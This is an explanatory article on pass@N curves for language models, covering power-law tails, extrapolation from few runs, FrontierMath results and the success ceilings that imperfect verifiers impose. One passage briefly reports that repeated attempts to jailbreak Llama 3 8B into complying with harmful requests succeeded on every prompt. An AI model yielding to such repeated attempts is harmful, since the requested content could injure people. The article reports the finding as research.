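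Deliberate design explains a broad spread well but a power-law tail poorly, because designers who removed the questions that were too hard would cut off the tail near p = 0, and failures would then fall exponentially. The tail also depends on the model. On the same 128 MATH problems, the fitted exponent rises from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which training raises the exponent up to a limit set by the questions.

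Selection is plausible but hard to measure, and at least one exception was published alongside the regular cases. Repeated attempts to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, or get it to comply with harmful requests, succeeded on every prompt, and the failures fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a tail of very hard prompts.

The formula for the fitted curves suggests another possible explanation. If -ln(pass@N) is a power law in N, then pass@N is exp(-K × e^(-b ln N)), with K a constant. As a function of ln N, this is the cumulative Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. Log-difficulty would follow this distribution if each question contained several hidden difficulties and the greatest of them determined how hard it was.

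This can't be exact for small N. The fit for the smallest Pythia model has K = 8.0 and b = 0.19, which implies that two runs succeed 2.7 times as often as one, but two independent runs can at most double the success rate. The explanation also needs the hidden difficulties to be numerous and roughly independent, and we can't check either condition from a pass@N curve.

The number of steps in a solution can also produce a power law. Suppose each step succeeds half the time, a question is solved only if all its steps succeed, and solutions with n + 1 steps are always 20% rarer than solutions with n. Each extra step then halves p and reduces the share of questions at least that hard by 20%. The share of questions with a success rate below p is therefore roughly proportional to p to the power ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so b is about 0.32, close to Levi's fitted values.

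That agreement proves nothing, since both numbers were chosen for illustration. But the example does show that a power law requires only that longer solutions become steadily rarer across the questions, so benchmark designers don't have to tune the difficulties carefully. If instead all solutions had about the same large number of steps, and the steps varied independently in difficulty, each question's log-difficulty would be a sum of many terms. The log-difficulties would then follow a bell curve, and the test would produce an S-curve.

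## What do measured curves look like, and how far can they be extrapolated?

Measured pass@N curves mostly rise smoothly over the tested range, and many look almost straight on a logarithmic axis. Extrapolating beyond that range is much less reliable, because the curve there depends on questions that the model has rarely or never solved.

### Large Language Monkeys

Brown and colleagues produced the first broad set of curves, using five collections of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder ones. MiniF2F-MATH requires formal proofs in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains reported faults in real software.

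On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 runs per problem, each a long exchange with tools for browsing and editing code. On the other four benchmarks, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters made 10,000 runs per problem. Newer models superseded all of these long ago, so the shapes of the curves now matter more than the scores.

DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one run per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With five runs, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one run in the same software framework and cost $51.

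We can test the ranked-question model on these scores by fitting its two parameters to the scores at one and 250 runs. The fitted model has a steepness a of 0.15 and predicts 29.2% at five runs. A straight line between the same two scores, with runs on a logarithmic axis, predicts 27.6%. The measured score of 29.6% is closer to the ranked-question model's prediction, but a single intermediate score on 300 problems is weak evidence.

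Some of the largest gains came from very weak models. Pythia-160M's success rate on MATH rose from 0.27% with one run to 57% with 10,000. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 runs, perhaps because their training data contained little code. Within a family of models, the curves for a given task had similar slopes and differed mainly by a sideways shift. The ranked-question model would produce this pattern if the models had the same a and different halfway ranks.

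Brown and colleagues fitted most curves with an exponentiated power law, the formula from the previous section in which -ln(pass@N) is proportional to N^(-b). Most of the fits were good, but some were visibly poor, such as the one for the smaller Llama model on MiniF2F-MATH. When b is positive, the formula predicts that pass@N approaches 100% as N grows, which is wrong if the model can never solve some of the questions.

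Without a perfect verifier, the actual success rate was far below pass@N. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's pass@N rose from 82.9% at 100 runs to 98.4% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by a second model's scores, and by a combination of the two. The best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, for reasons covered in the next section.

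### Noise at the end of the curve

The unbiased estimator described earlier is right on average, but it becomes very noisy when N is close to the number of runs made.

Suppose a question has p = 0.001 and the model makes 1,000 runs. The true pass@1,000 is 63%, but the estimate is 0% if no run succeeds, which has a probability of 37%, and 100% otherwise. The estimates average 63%, though no single experiment gives a value near that. At N = 10, the same 1,000 runs give an estimate much closer to the true value of 1%. It is 0% with no successes, 1% with one and 2% with two.

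Averaging over many questions reduces the noise, but some benchmarks are short. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which compares models before and after researchers remove some of their parameters, uses 2,048 runs on each of the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME. A single lucky success on an otherwise unsolved problem raises the score at the end of the curve by 3.3 percentage points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 1,024 runs per question on earlier AIME exams and traces the change in pass@1,024 after further training to individual questions that only one version of the model ever solved.

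A smooth curve is not evidence of precision either. For each question, the estimator computes pass@N at every N from the same count of successes, so an error in that count shifts the whole curve. The points on the curve are therefore not independent measurements, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

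FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is very unlikely to guess one correctly. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted each of the 290 private problems in the benchmark's three lower tiers 32 times.

| N | pass@N | Gain from doubling N | Problems solved |
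|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 123 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | 134 |

The gains shrank steadily, by about one point per doubling on average, whereas on a straight line they would have stayed constant. Extending this pattern, Epoch AI projected a gain of 0.5 points from the next doubling and none after that. Allowing for a somewhat longer tail, it guessed that GPT-5's curve would level off below 50%.

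The result depends heavily on the assumption that gains shrink by a constant amount with each doubling. We could equally assume that they shrink by a constant ratio. The gains fell from 5.4 to 1.5 points over four doublings, a factor of about 0.73 per doubling. At that ratio, the remaining gains would add up to 1.5 × 0.73 / 0.27, or about 4 points, and the ceiling would be about 50%. If every further doubling added 1.5 points, as the last one did, there would be no ceiling below 100%.

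| Assumption about further doublings | N = 64 | N = 1,024 | Unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains shrink by one point each time | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Gains shrink by a constant ratio | 47.3% | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| Gains stay at 1.5 points | 47.7% | 53.7% | 100% |

Another 32 runs would hardly help to choose between these assumptions, because their predictions range only from one to five newly solved problems, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

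The choice of assumption matters even more for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web. It scored 27% with one run and 49% with 16, and each doubling of runs added 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points in turn. Epoch AI again assumed that gains would shrink by about a point each time, which leaves 6 more points to gain and a ceiling of 55%. If each gain is instead about 0.83 times the previous one, 20 more points remain and the ceiling is 69%. Both assumptions fit the measured gains well.

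The theory gives some reason to prefer the constant ratio. The expected gain from another run is the average of p(1 - p)^N, which stays above zero as long as any question has p strictly between 0 and 1. Gains that shrink by a fixed amount eventually reach zero, so that pattern can't continue exactly. A constant ratio corresponds to a power law that approaches a ceiling, with a tail exponent b of about 0.46 for GPT-5. This curve is possible, but the data don't show that it is the right one.

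The exponentiated power law of Brown and colleagues does worse. When fitted to GPT-5's scores at N = 1 and N = 32, it misses the scores in between by up to 3 points. It predicts 62% at N = 1,024.

Whatever the mix of question difficulties, the model implies that the expected gain from a run is never larger than that from the run before. Runs 17 to 32 added 1.5 points, so the next 32 runs can add at most about 3 points, apart from sampling noise, and pass@64 should be no higher than about 49%. For N = 1,024, the same argument allows a gain of 93 points, which would take the rate past 100%, so prediction is fairly safe for one doubling but not for the five needed to reach 1,024.

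The ceiling is specific to one model and set-up. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on the same three tiers.

### Impossible or merely rare?

To check the ceiling, Epoch AI randomly chose ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that a large share of the unsolved problems needed only a few more tries, but the test was weak.

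The models Epoch had run had together solved 165 of the 290 problems, so the ten were drawn from the remaining 125. If GPT-5 could have solved 30 of these with 100 more tries, enough to raise its score by 10 points, a random draw of ten would still have missed all 30 about 6% of the time. If it could have solved 15, a gain of 5 points, the draw would have missed all 15 about 26% of the time. The pool also excluded 31 problems that other models had solved but GPT-5 had not, and these were probably the easiest of GPT-5's unsolved problems.

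Failing 132 times also doesn't show that a problem is impossible. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Each run then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the model needs 709 runs for an even chance of solving the problem. With 132 runs, its chance is only 12%. If we start out thinking that a problem is equally likely to be impossible or of this ten-step kind, 132 failures raise the probability that it is impossible from 50% to only 53%.

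If T runs all fail, we can be 95% confident only that p, the probability of success per run, is below about 3/T. That bound is about 2% for 132 runs, 0.15% for 2,048 and 0.03% for 10,000. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* therefore warns that the successes missing from its curves may be rare rather than impossible.

How we treat problems with no observed successes can affect a forecast. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the published runs of Brown and colleagues. The larger Llama model had no success in 10,000 runs on 87 of 140 CodeContests problems. If we treat the observed success rates as exact, so that these problems have p = 0, the model fails on 71.3% of all problems at N = 1,000. Adding half a success to every count, a common statistical correction, lowers this to 67.8%.

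People can sometimes find out why a model never solves a problem by inspecting the problem itself. The larger Llama model failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and Brown and colleagues found that the official answer to that problem was wrong. More sampling would not have revealed this, because the model would also fail every attempt at a problem that was too hard for it.

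### Repeated runs on harder mathematics

Epoch has also repeated runs on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which had 48 private problems at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, so only four were solved in both runs. Luck considerably affected which problems it solved, though the runs also used different set-ups, which may explain part of the difference.

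In 2026, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, at its "xhigh" setting, and found a pass@10 of 38%. One of these runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. Across all runs up to then, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems (42%), only about two more than GPT-5.4 solved in these ten runs. With so few problems, each one changes the score by about 2 percentage points, which makes the shape of a curve hard to make out.

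A newer benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, collects 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A run succeeds if it produces a proof or disproof that the Lean checker accepts, so the verifier is close to perfect. In the official evaluation, with one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%). Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

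Epoch also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, mostly with larger budgets. Over all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures.

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures had two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. The observed success rate per attempt, averaged over all 68 conjectures, is about 4.7%, while the model resolved 7.4% of the conjectures at least once. These figures differ only because of three conjectures on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

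The numbers do not form a proper pass@N curve, because budgets and set-ups varied and some conjectures had more attempts than others. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against reading them as a benchmark score. Three failures are also weak evidence that a conjecture is out of a model's reach, since a model with a success probability of p = 0.2 per attempt fails three times in a row about half the time. Gathering more evidence through repeated attempts is expensive. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

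The costs in the table also show that p depends on the budget for each run. With a limit of $100, only two of the six successful attempts on problem 74 would have finished. More generally, Singh and Singh note that changing a limit, the method of extracting answers or the scoring changes the probability that an evaluation measures. A curve plotted against N is therefore meaningful only for runs with the same settings. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study that varies both the budget per attempt and the number of attempts.

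By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the 17 were solved in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. GPT-6 Astra had failed to resolve at least 12 of the 17 in Epoch's attempts. A short run of failures is therefore weak evidence about whether a problem can be solved, though these results don't show whether more attempts by the same model would have succeeded.

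### Predicting a curve from few runs

If researchers can't run each question 10,000 times, they have to predict pass@N at large N from a much smaller sample. The simplest method is to calculate pass@N for small N, plot it on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues criticize this method because the plotted points are not independent and differ in how noisy they are, and because the true curve may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at large N. In their tests, some of the extrapolated lines went past 100%.

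The last of these faults is easy to reproduce. Suppose p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 for 90% of questions, and follows a Beta distribution with b = 0.1 and c = 1, which contains many very hard questions, for the other 10%. The unsolved share is 54% at N = 1 and 16% at N = 10. A power law through these two points predicts that 0.4% will be unsolved at N = 10,000, but the true figure is 3.8%, nearly ten times as high. The error arises because the hard minority determines almost all of the later part of the curve while having little effect on the early part.

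Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit the distribution of p first and calculate the curve from it. Their method has three steps:

1. Count the successes on each question and choose a flexible family of distributions, such as a Beta distribution rescaled to a smaller range.
2. Divide the range of p into bins and adjust the distribution until it puts about the right share of questions in each bin. Questions without any success go into the lowest bin, between 0 and 1 divided by the number of runs.
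3. Put the fitted distribution into the averaging formula for pass@N, and read off the exponent b.

The second step avoids setting p to zero for unsolved questions. The method uses only the number of these questions, and the shape of the fitted distribution determines how p varies among them.

With all 10,000 runs per question on MATH, the distribution method and the straight-line method gave similar exponents for the Pythia models. To compare the methods on less data, Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial results with a known exponent and used only part of them. The distribution method's relative error was about ten times smaller, and it reached the same accuracy with 2 to 4 orders of magnitude less computation. However, these gains come from artificial data that really did follow a power law. The method still worked well when the assumed family of distributions was somewhat wrong.

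Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers, and the later one criticises the earlier method. The bins distort the fitted distribution and put too many questions near p = 0, so the predictions of pass@N at large N are too low. Kazdan and colleagues drop the bins, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, and choose the b and c that make the observed counts of successes most probable. This beta-binomial fit works even if some questions have had more runs than others.

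They also change how the runs are shared out. Once the model has solved a question several times, pass@1,000 is almost the same whether that question's p is 0.25 or 0.75. So each new run goes to the question with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. The benefit is clearest in an artificial test where half the questions have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible, so the true pass@1,000 is 50%. If every question gets the same small number of runs, the fit doesn't separate the impossible questions from hard ones, and its prediction is too high. Concentrating the runs on the unsolved half brings the prediction down to the right value much sooner.

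Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on real data by hiding most of the runs that Brown and colleagues had published and trying to predict the hidden results from the remaining runs. One comparison used 10,000 runs in total, or about 78 per problem on MATH, to predict pass@N up to N = 1,000. On MATH, their method had the smallest error for almost every combination of N and total number of runs.

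In another artificial test, with 64 questions, four runs per question and N = 1,000, the beta-binomial fit had a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the method with bins. But the test favored the beta-binomial fit, because p was uniform between 0 and 1, which is a case of the Beta distribution that the fit assumes. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't resolve success rates below 1 in 10,000, and that AI companies may need forecasts for far larger N.

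Singh and Singh show that n runs per question determine pass@N only up to N = n, except in special cases. Beyond that point, different distributions of p can produce exactly the same pattern of successes but different values of pass@N, so such a forecast depends partly on the assumed distribution. Testing more questions doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it only measures the same pattern more precisely.

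For example, suppose p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 on one test, while on another, half the questions have p = 0.2113 and half have p = 0.7887. With three runs per question, both tests give zero, one, two and three successes on a quarter of the questions each. Nobody could tell the tests apart from these counts, even with a million questions. Yet after ten runs, 9.1% of questions remain unsolved on the first test and 4.7% on the second. After 100 runs, the shares are 1% and about 1 in 40 billion.

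Singh and Singh then measured how serious the problem is on real success rates. They took the rates from the 10,000 published runs, imagined an unlimited number of questions with only 16 runs each, and calculated the range of values for the share of questions left unsolved at N = 1,000 that would fit the resulting counts. On MATH, the top of the range was 183 times the bottom for the smaller Llama model and 2,612 times for the larger one. With 64 runs per question, the ranges on MATH shrank to about 3%.

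A moderate number of runs per question can be enough for a long extrapolation, at least when the limited number of questions adds little noise. The number of runs needed varies by benchmark. Singh and Singh recommend that researchers report three results separately: direct estimates, the range that the data allow, and forecasts that rely on an assumed distribution.

They also checked the beta-binomial forecasts against the full set of runs. In three of their four cases, the predicted failure rate was between 4.5% and 29% above the upper end of the plausible range, in relative terms. For the larger Llama model on GSM8K, it was at least 85 times too low. The model solved one problem in that set only 13 times in 10,000 runs and every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth distribution fitted to the counts gave far too little weight to the outlier. The absolute error is tiny, because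 this problem leaves only about 0.2% of the benchmark unsolved at N = 1,000. It would matter much more for estimating how often the system still fails than for estimating its score.

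## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

Best-of-N sampling reaches pass@N only with a perfect verifier, and most real verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. These mistakes cap the success rate, no matter how many samples the model generates.

Suppose that the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and that the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. A run produces a correct answer, which the verifier accepts, with probability p. It produces a wrong answer that the verifier also accepts with probability (1 - p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer and the model starts again from the same position. Only the first two outcomes end the search, so the probability that the submitted answer is right is

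p / (p + (1 - p)f)

The number of runs doesn't appear in this formula because a larger budget makes the verifier more likely to accept something but doesn't change the probability that the accepted answer is right. If the budget ends after N runs and an unanswered question counts as a failure, the success rate is the ceiling multiplied by 1 - ((1 - p)(1 - f))^N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the success rate is the same if the system completes all N runs and submits a random one of the accepted answers.

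For f = 1%, the formula gives these success rates:

| p | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Unlimited N | Perfect verifier, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.8% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | ≈100% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 43.5% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 63.2% |

If a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f. Suppose f = 1%. When each sample has a p = 10% chance of being right, an accepted answer is right about 92% of the time, but when p = 0.1%, it is right only about 9% of the time. When p is far below f, the success rate never gets much above p/f, however many samples are drawn.

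The verifier's mistakes hardly matter when there are few runs. Iyengar shows that false positives can lower the success rate by at most Nf, which is 10 percentage points for ten runs at f = 1%. The actual loss in the table's first column never exceeds 2.3 points. Testing a system with few runs can therefore make its verifier look nearly perfect.

Verifiers also reject some correct answers. If the verifier accepts only a share t of them, the ceiling becomes tp / (tp + (1 - p)f). When f is above zero, a verifier that rejects half of the correct answers has the same ceiling as one that accepts them all but has twice the false-positive rate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats these rejections as the less serious error because the model can try again. That is right only when f is zero, as it is for a sound proof checker.

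### Where the straight line stops

In the ranked-question model, the log-odds of success fall by a from each question to the next. Multiplying all the odds by 1/f therefore moves the whole difficulty curve ln(1/f)/a ranks to the right. With unlimited runs, the chance of success again follows a logistic curve along the ranking, but its halfway rank is

h + ln(1/f)/a

For a = 0.1 and f = 1%, the halfway rank shifts by 46, from 19 to 65, and the score stops rising at about 64 out of 100.

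We can also follow the curve on its way there. With a perfect verifier, run N + 1 adds 1/(aN) solved questions. With an imperfect one, it adds anything only if the verifier has rejected all the wrong answers before it, so the gain becomes

(1 - f)^N / (aN)

The new factor is close to 1 while N is well below 1/f and shrinks quickly once N exceeds 1/f. The gains add up to ln(1/f)/a, which matches the shift. The table gives the expected scores for a = 0.1, summed over the 100 questions.

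| N | Perfect verifier | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| 100 | 70 | 69 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 84 | 64 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 85 | 64 |

The ceiling equals a perfect verifier's score at about N = 0.56/f, or 56 runs for f = 1%. Cutting f tenfold raises the ceiling by 2.3/a questions, the same gain a perfect verifier gets from ten times as many runs. The rise from 64 to 85 in the table is slightly smaller than 23 because the questions start to run out. For the ceiling to match a perfect verifier's score at 10,000 runs, f has to be around 1 in 18,000.

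This calculation gives every question the same f, but a real verifier's f varies between questions. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for contest problems against the tests published with each problem, f was zero for most problems and high for a few. The success rate can then approach 100% on some questions but has a very low ceiling on others, so the total score can flatten more gradually than in the table.

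### Incomplete unit tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and other researchers later wrote far more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough tests to determine whether a program was correct. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The share of accepted programs that were correct, averaged over tasks, gives the score a model would reach with unlimited samples.

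This share was lower for weaker models, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. Some models had a ceiling below the score that GPT-4o reached with a single attempt, so no number of runs would have let them match it. The mistakes were often mundane. For a task that asks for a function returning only the positive numbers in a list, a small model wrote a program that also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

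Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analysed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

The ceiling formula predicts this pattern even if every model has the same f, meaning that weak models' wrong programs are no more likely to pass the tests than strong models' are. A model with a lower p produces fewer correct programs for each wrong one that passes. Iyengar calculated f from the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, and found that it rises with ability. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's wrong programs are closer to correct.

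The two findings are compatible because p rises along with f. On a single task, p = 10% and f = 1.5% give a ceiling of 88%, while p = 85% and f = 31% give 95%. But a developer who measures a verifier's errors on one model can't assume f will be the same for the next model.

### When a wrong answer costs more than none

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, and under that rule more runs never lower the expected score. In practice, a hidden bug can be worse than an unsolved task. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a system 1 point for a correct program, 0 points if no program passed the verifier, and a penalty of up to 8 points for a wrong program that passed. Even when computation was free, the best number of runs was often below ten. At a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models compared, and with a high enough penalty it is zero.

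A stylised version of their data for Llama 3.1 8B shows why. In this version, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With a penalty of 1 point, the first run gains an average of 0.45 points per task, the second gains 0.02, and the third loses 0.01. After two rejections, 97% of the tasks still open are hard. On these, a run has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that passes.

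In general, another run on a question is worthwhile only if the odds p/(1 - p) exceed f times the penalty. Nobody knows p for a given question in advance, but every rejection is evidence that it is low.

The best number of runs is not low for every model. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives increased much more gradually with N, and the best number of runs was far higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this. They also don't say what penalty fits a given use, which would differ greatly between a throwaway script and a login system.

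### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In mathematics, the usual automatic check compares the final answer with an answer key, so it accepts lucky guesses as well as real solutions. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked answers at random would have p = 0.001 on every question and a pass@1,000 of 63%.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions from Llama and Qwen models step by step. The readers marked a solution as a false positive if its final answer was right but its reasoning contained a serious gap or error. In one response to an AIME problem, the model listed seven steps, carried out none of them and then gave the correct answer.

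Accuracy generally rose with N whether it was measured with the answer key or by readers, but the gap between the two measures persisted. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and they affected pass@N more than best-of-N, in which a learned score picked the solution. This is probably because pass@N needs only one matching answer among hundreds, and on a hard question a lone match is often an accident. Wang and colleagues conclude that the true upper limit of repeated sampling is well below the automatically scored pass@N. They tested no models trained to produce long chains of reasoning, so false-positive rates may differ for current systems.

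Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, found an even larger gap in geometry. They took 195 problems that a small fine-tuned model had answered correctly at least once, and used GPT-5.4 to check one solution to each that reached the correct answer. GPT-5.4 judged that only 12 of the 195 derivations followed from the given facts. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. But the 195 solutions were not a random sample, and roughly 12% of the rejections concerned facts that the written problem did not settle.

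Whether these cases count as errors depends on what the user wants. The response is useless to someone who needs a proof, but someone who needs only the number has a correct answer, although they may have little reason to trust it.

### Scores in place of verdicts

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, so f depends on the threshold we choose for accepting an answer. A higher threshold lets through fewer wrong answers, but it also rejects more correct ones and makes the search longer. An ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of correct answers that score above the threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible threshold.

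Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out what this curve implies for a single question. They compare best-of-N, which here submits the answer with the highest score, with rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above the threshold. If the ROC curve starts at the origin with slope r, both methods approach the same limit as compute grows:

rp / (rp + 1 - p)

This is the earlier ceiling with f = 1/r. The slope r is how many times more often correct answers get the very highest scores than wrong answers do. If r = 100, the verifier has the same ceiling as a pass/fail test with f = 1%. The ceiling is 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one.

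The two methods differ when the number of runs is finite. For the same average number of runs, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N, provided that higher-scoring answers are never less likely to be correct. Rejection sampling can stop as soon as an answer scores high enough, while best-of-N always makes all N runs. But best-of-N uses a predictable amount of compute and can make its runs in parallel.

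With few samples, accuracy depends on how well the verifier filters out bad answers overall, but with many samples it depends only on the answers the verifier scores highest. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy with few samples is therefore almost no help in predicting accuracy with many. For any accuracy curve that is measured up to some N and levels off below 100%, some verifiers match the curve arbitrarily closely over that range but eventually reach 100%, while others match it just as closely but eventually fall to zero.

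A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that p = 10% and that the verifier ranks correct answers above wrong ones, except that one wrong answer in a thousand contains a flaw that earns it the top score. Best-of-N then succeeds if at least one run is correct and no run has the flaw:

| N | Success rate | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 50 | 95% | 99.5% |
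| 100 | 91% | ≈100% |
| 1,000 | 41% | ≈100% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | ≈100% |

A verifier may give high scores to answers with a rare flaw. Ten runs show no sign of the problem, but in a thousand the model will probably produce such an answer by chance, and best-of-N will select it. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Dorner and colleagues prove that when every answer is either right or wrong, more runs can make best-of-N less accurate only if some higher scores go with a lower chance of being right.

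In the experiments, the verifiers were language models that scored answers to grade-school word problems. On one question, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to three runs, after which their accuracies diverged. The accuracies of two verifiers diverged similarly over the whole test set. The proofs cover only single questions, and averages over many questions may be easier to predict.

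### Choosing without a checker

Without a verifier, a system can submit the most common answer, as OpenAI did with 64 samples per AIME problem. Majority voting can do very well even when p is low. If 30% of runs give the correct answer and the wrong answers are all different, the vote almost always succeeds. But as N grows, the vote converges on whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If 40% of runs give the correct answer and 60% give the same wrong one, a vote among 101 runs succeeds only about 2% of the time.

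With many runs, majority voting solves a question if the model's most common answer is correct and fails it otherwise, so the score levels off at the share of questions where that answer is correct. The score can fall on the way there, because voting first gets the easy questions right and may then lose hard questions that a single run sometimes got right. The levelling off helps explain why majority voting on MATH fell so far behind pass@N in the experiments of Brown and colleagues. Voting also needs short answers that can match exactly, which rules out most programs and proofs.

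Yue and Qu measured this gap on 441 hard geometry problems, using a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters to generate 16 solutions per problem. They trained a second model to estimate whether each solution was correct. All the selection methods chose from the same 16 solutions.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One run | 24.2% |
| Majority vote | 33.6% |
| Solution with the highest score | 36.5% |
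| Vote weighted by score | 38.0% |
| Any of the 16 runs correct (pass@16) | 68.9% |

Going from 8 to 16 runs raised pass@N by 8.6 percentage points but the weighted vote by only 0.1. The new correct answers mostly appeared once or twice among the 16, the case where selection works worst. When only one solution was correct, choosing the highest-scoring solution succeeded 15% of the time and the weighted vote 5%, compared with 6% for a random choice. With three or more correct solutions, the weighted vote succeeded 76% of the time.

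The later gains in pass@N come from questions whose per-sample success rate p is near 1/N. These questions typically have one or two correct runs out of N. A proof checker can identify a single correct run, but a vote or a weak score needs several, so voting and weak scores fail on the questions that produce the later gains.

### Can better verifiers close the gap?

The ceiling depends on the verifier, so improving the verifier can raise it. If two tests each accept 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, requiring an answer to pass both lowers f to 1%. In the ranked-question model with a = 0.1, this raises the ceiling from 42 to 64.

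Verifiers' mistakes are rarely independent. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models that had judged answers to 500 problems from MATH. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the success rate hardly changed. Majority voting amplifies the most common verdict, so it raises the ceiling on the success rate only if it increases the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances.

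On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine verifier verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with 4 runs per question, 3.3 with 16, and 4.8 with 64. The gain grew with N, as we would expect if the extra verdicts raised the ceiling on accuracy.

Combining different kinds of weak verifier gives similarly mixed results. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* introduced Weaver, which merges the outputs of many judges and scoring models into one score. Iyengar submitted the answer with the highest Weaver score and got 86% to 93% of the MATH problems right, depending on the number of runs, compared with about 81% when judges selected the answer. On GPQA, the same method got only about 43% right, which was lower than the accuracy from using a single judge's verdict.

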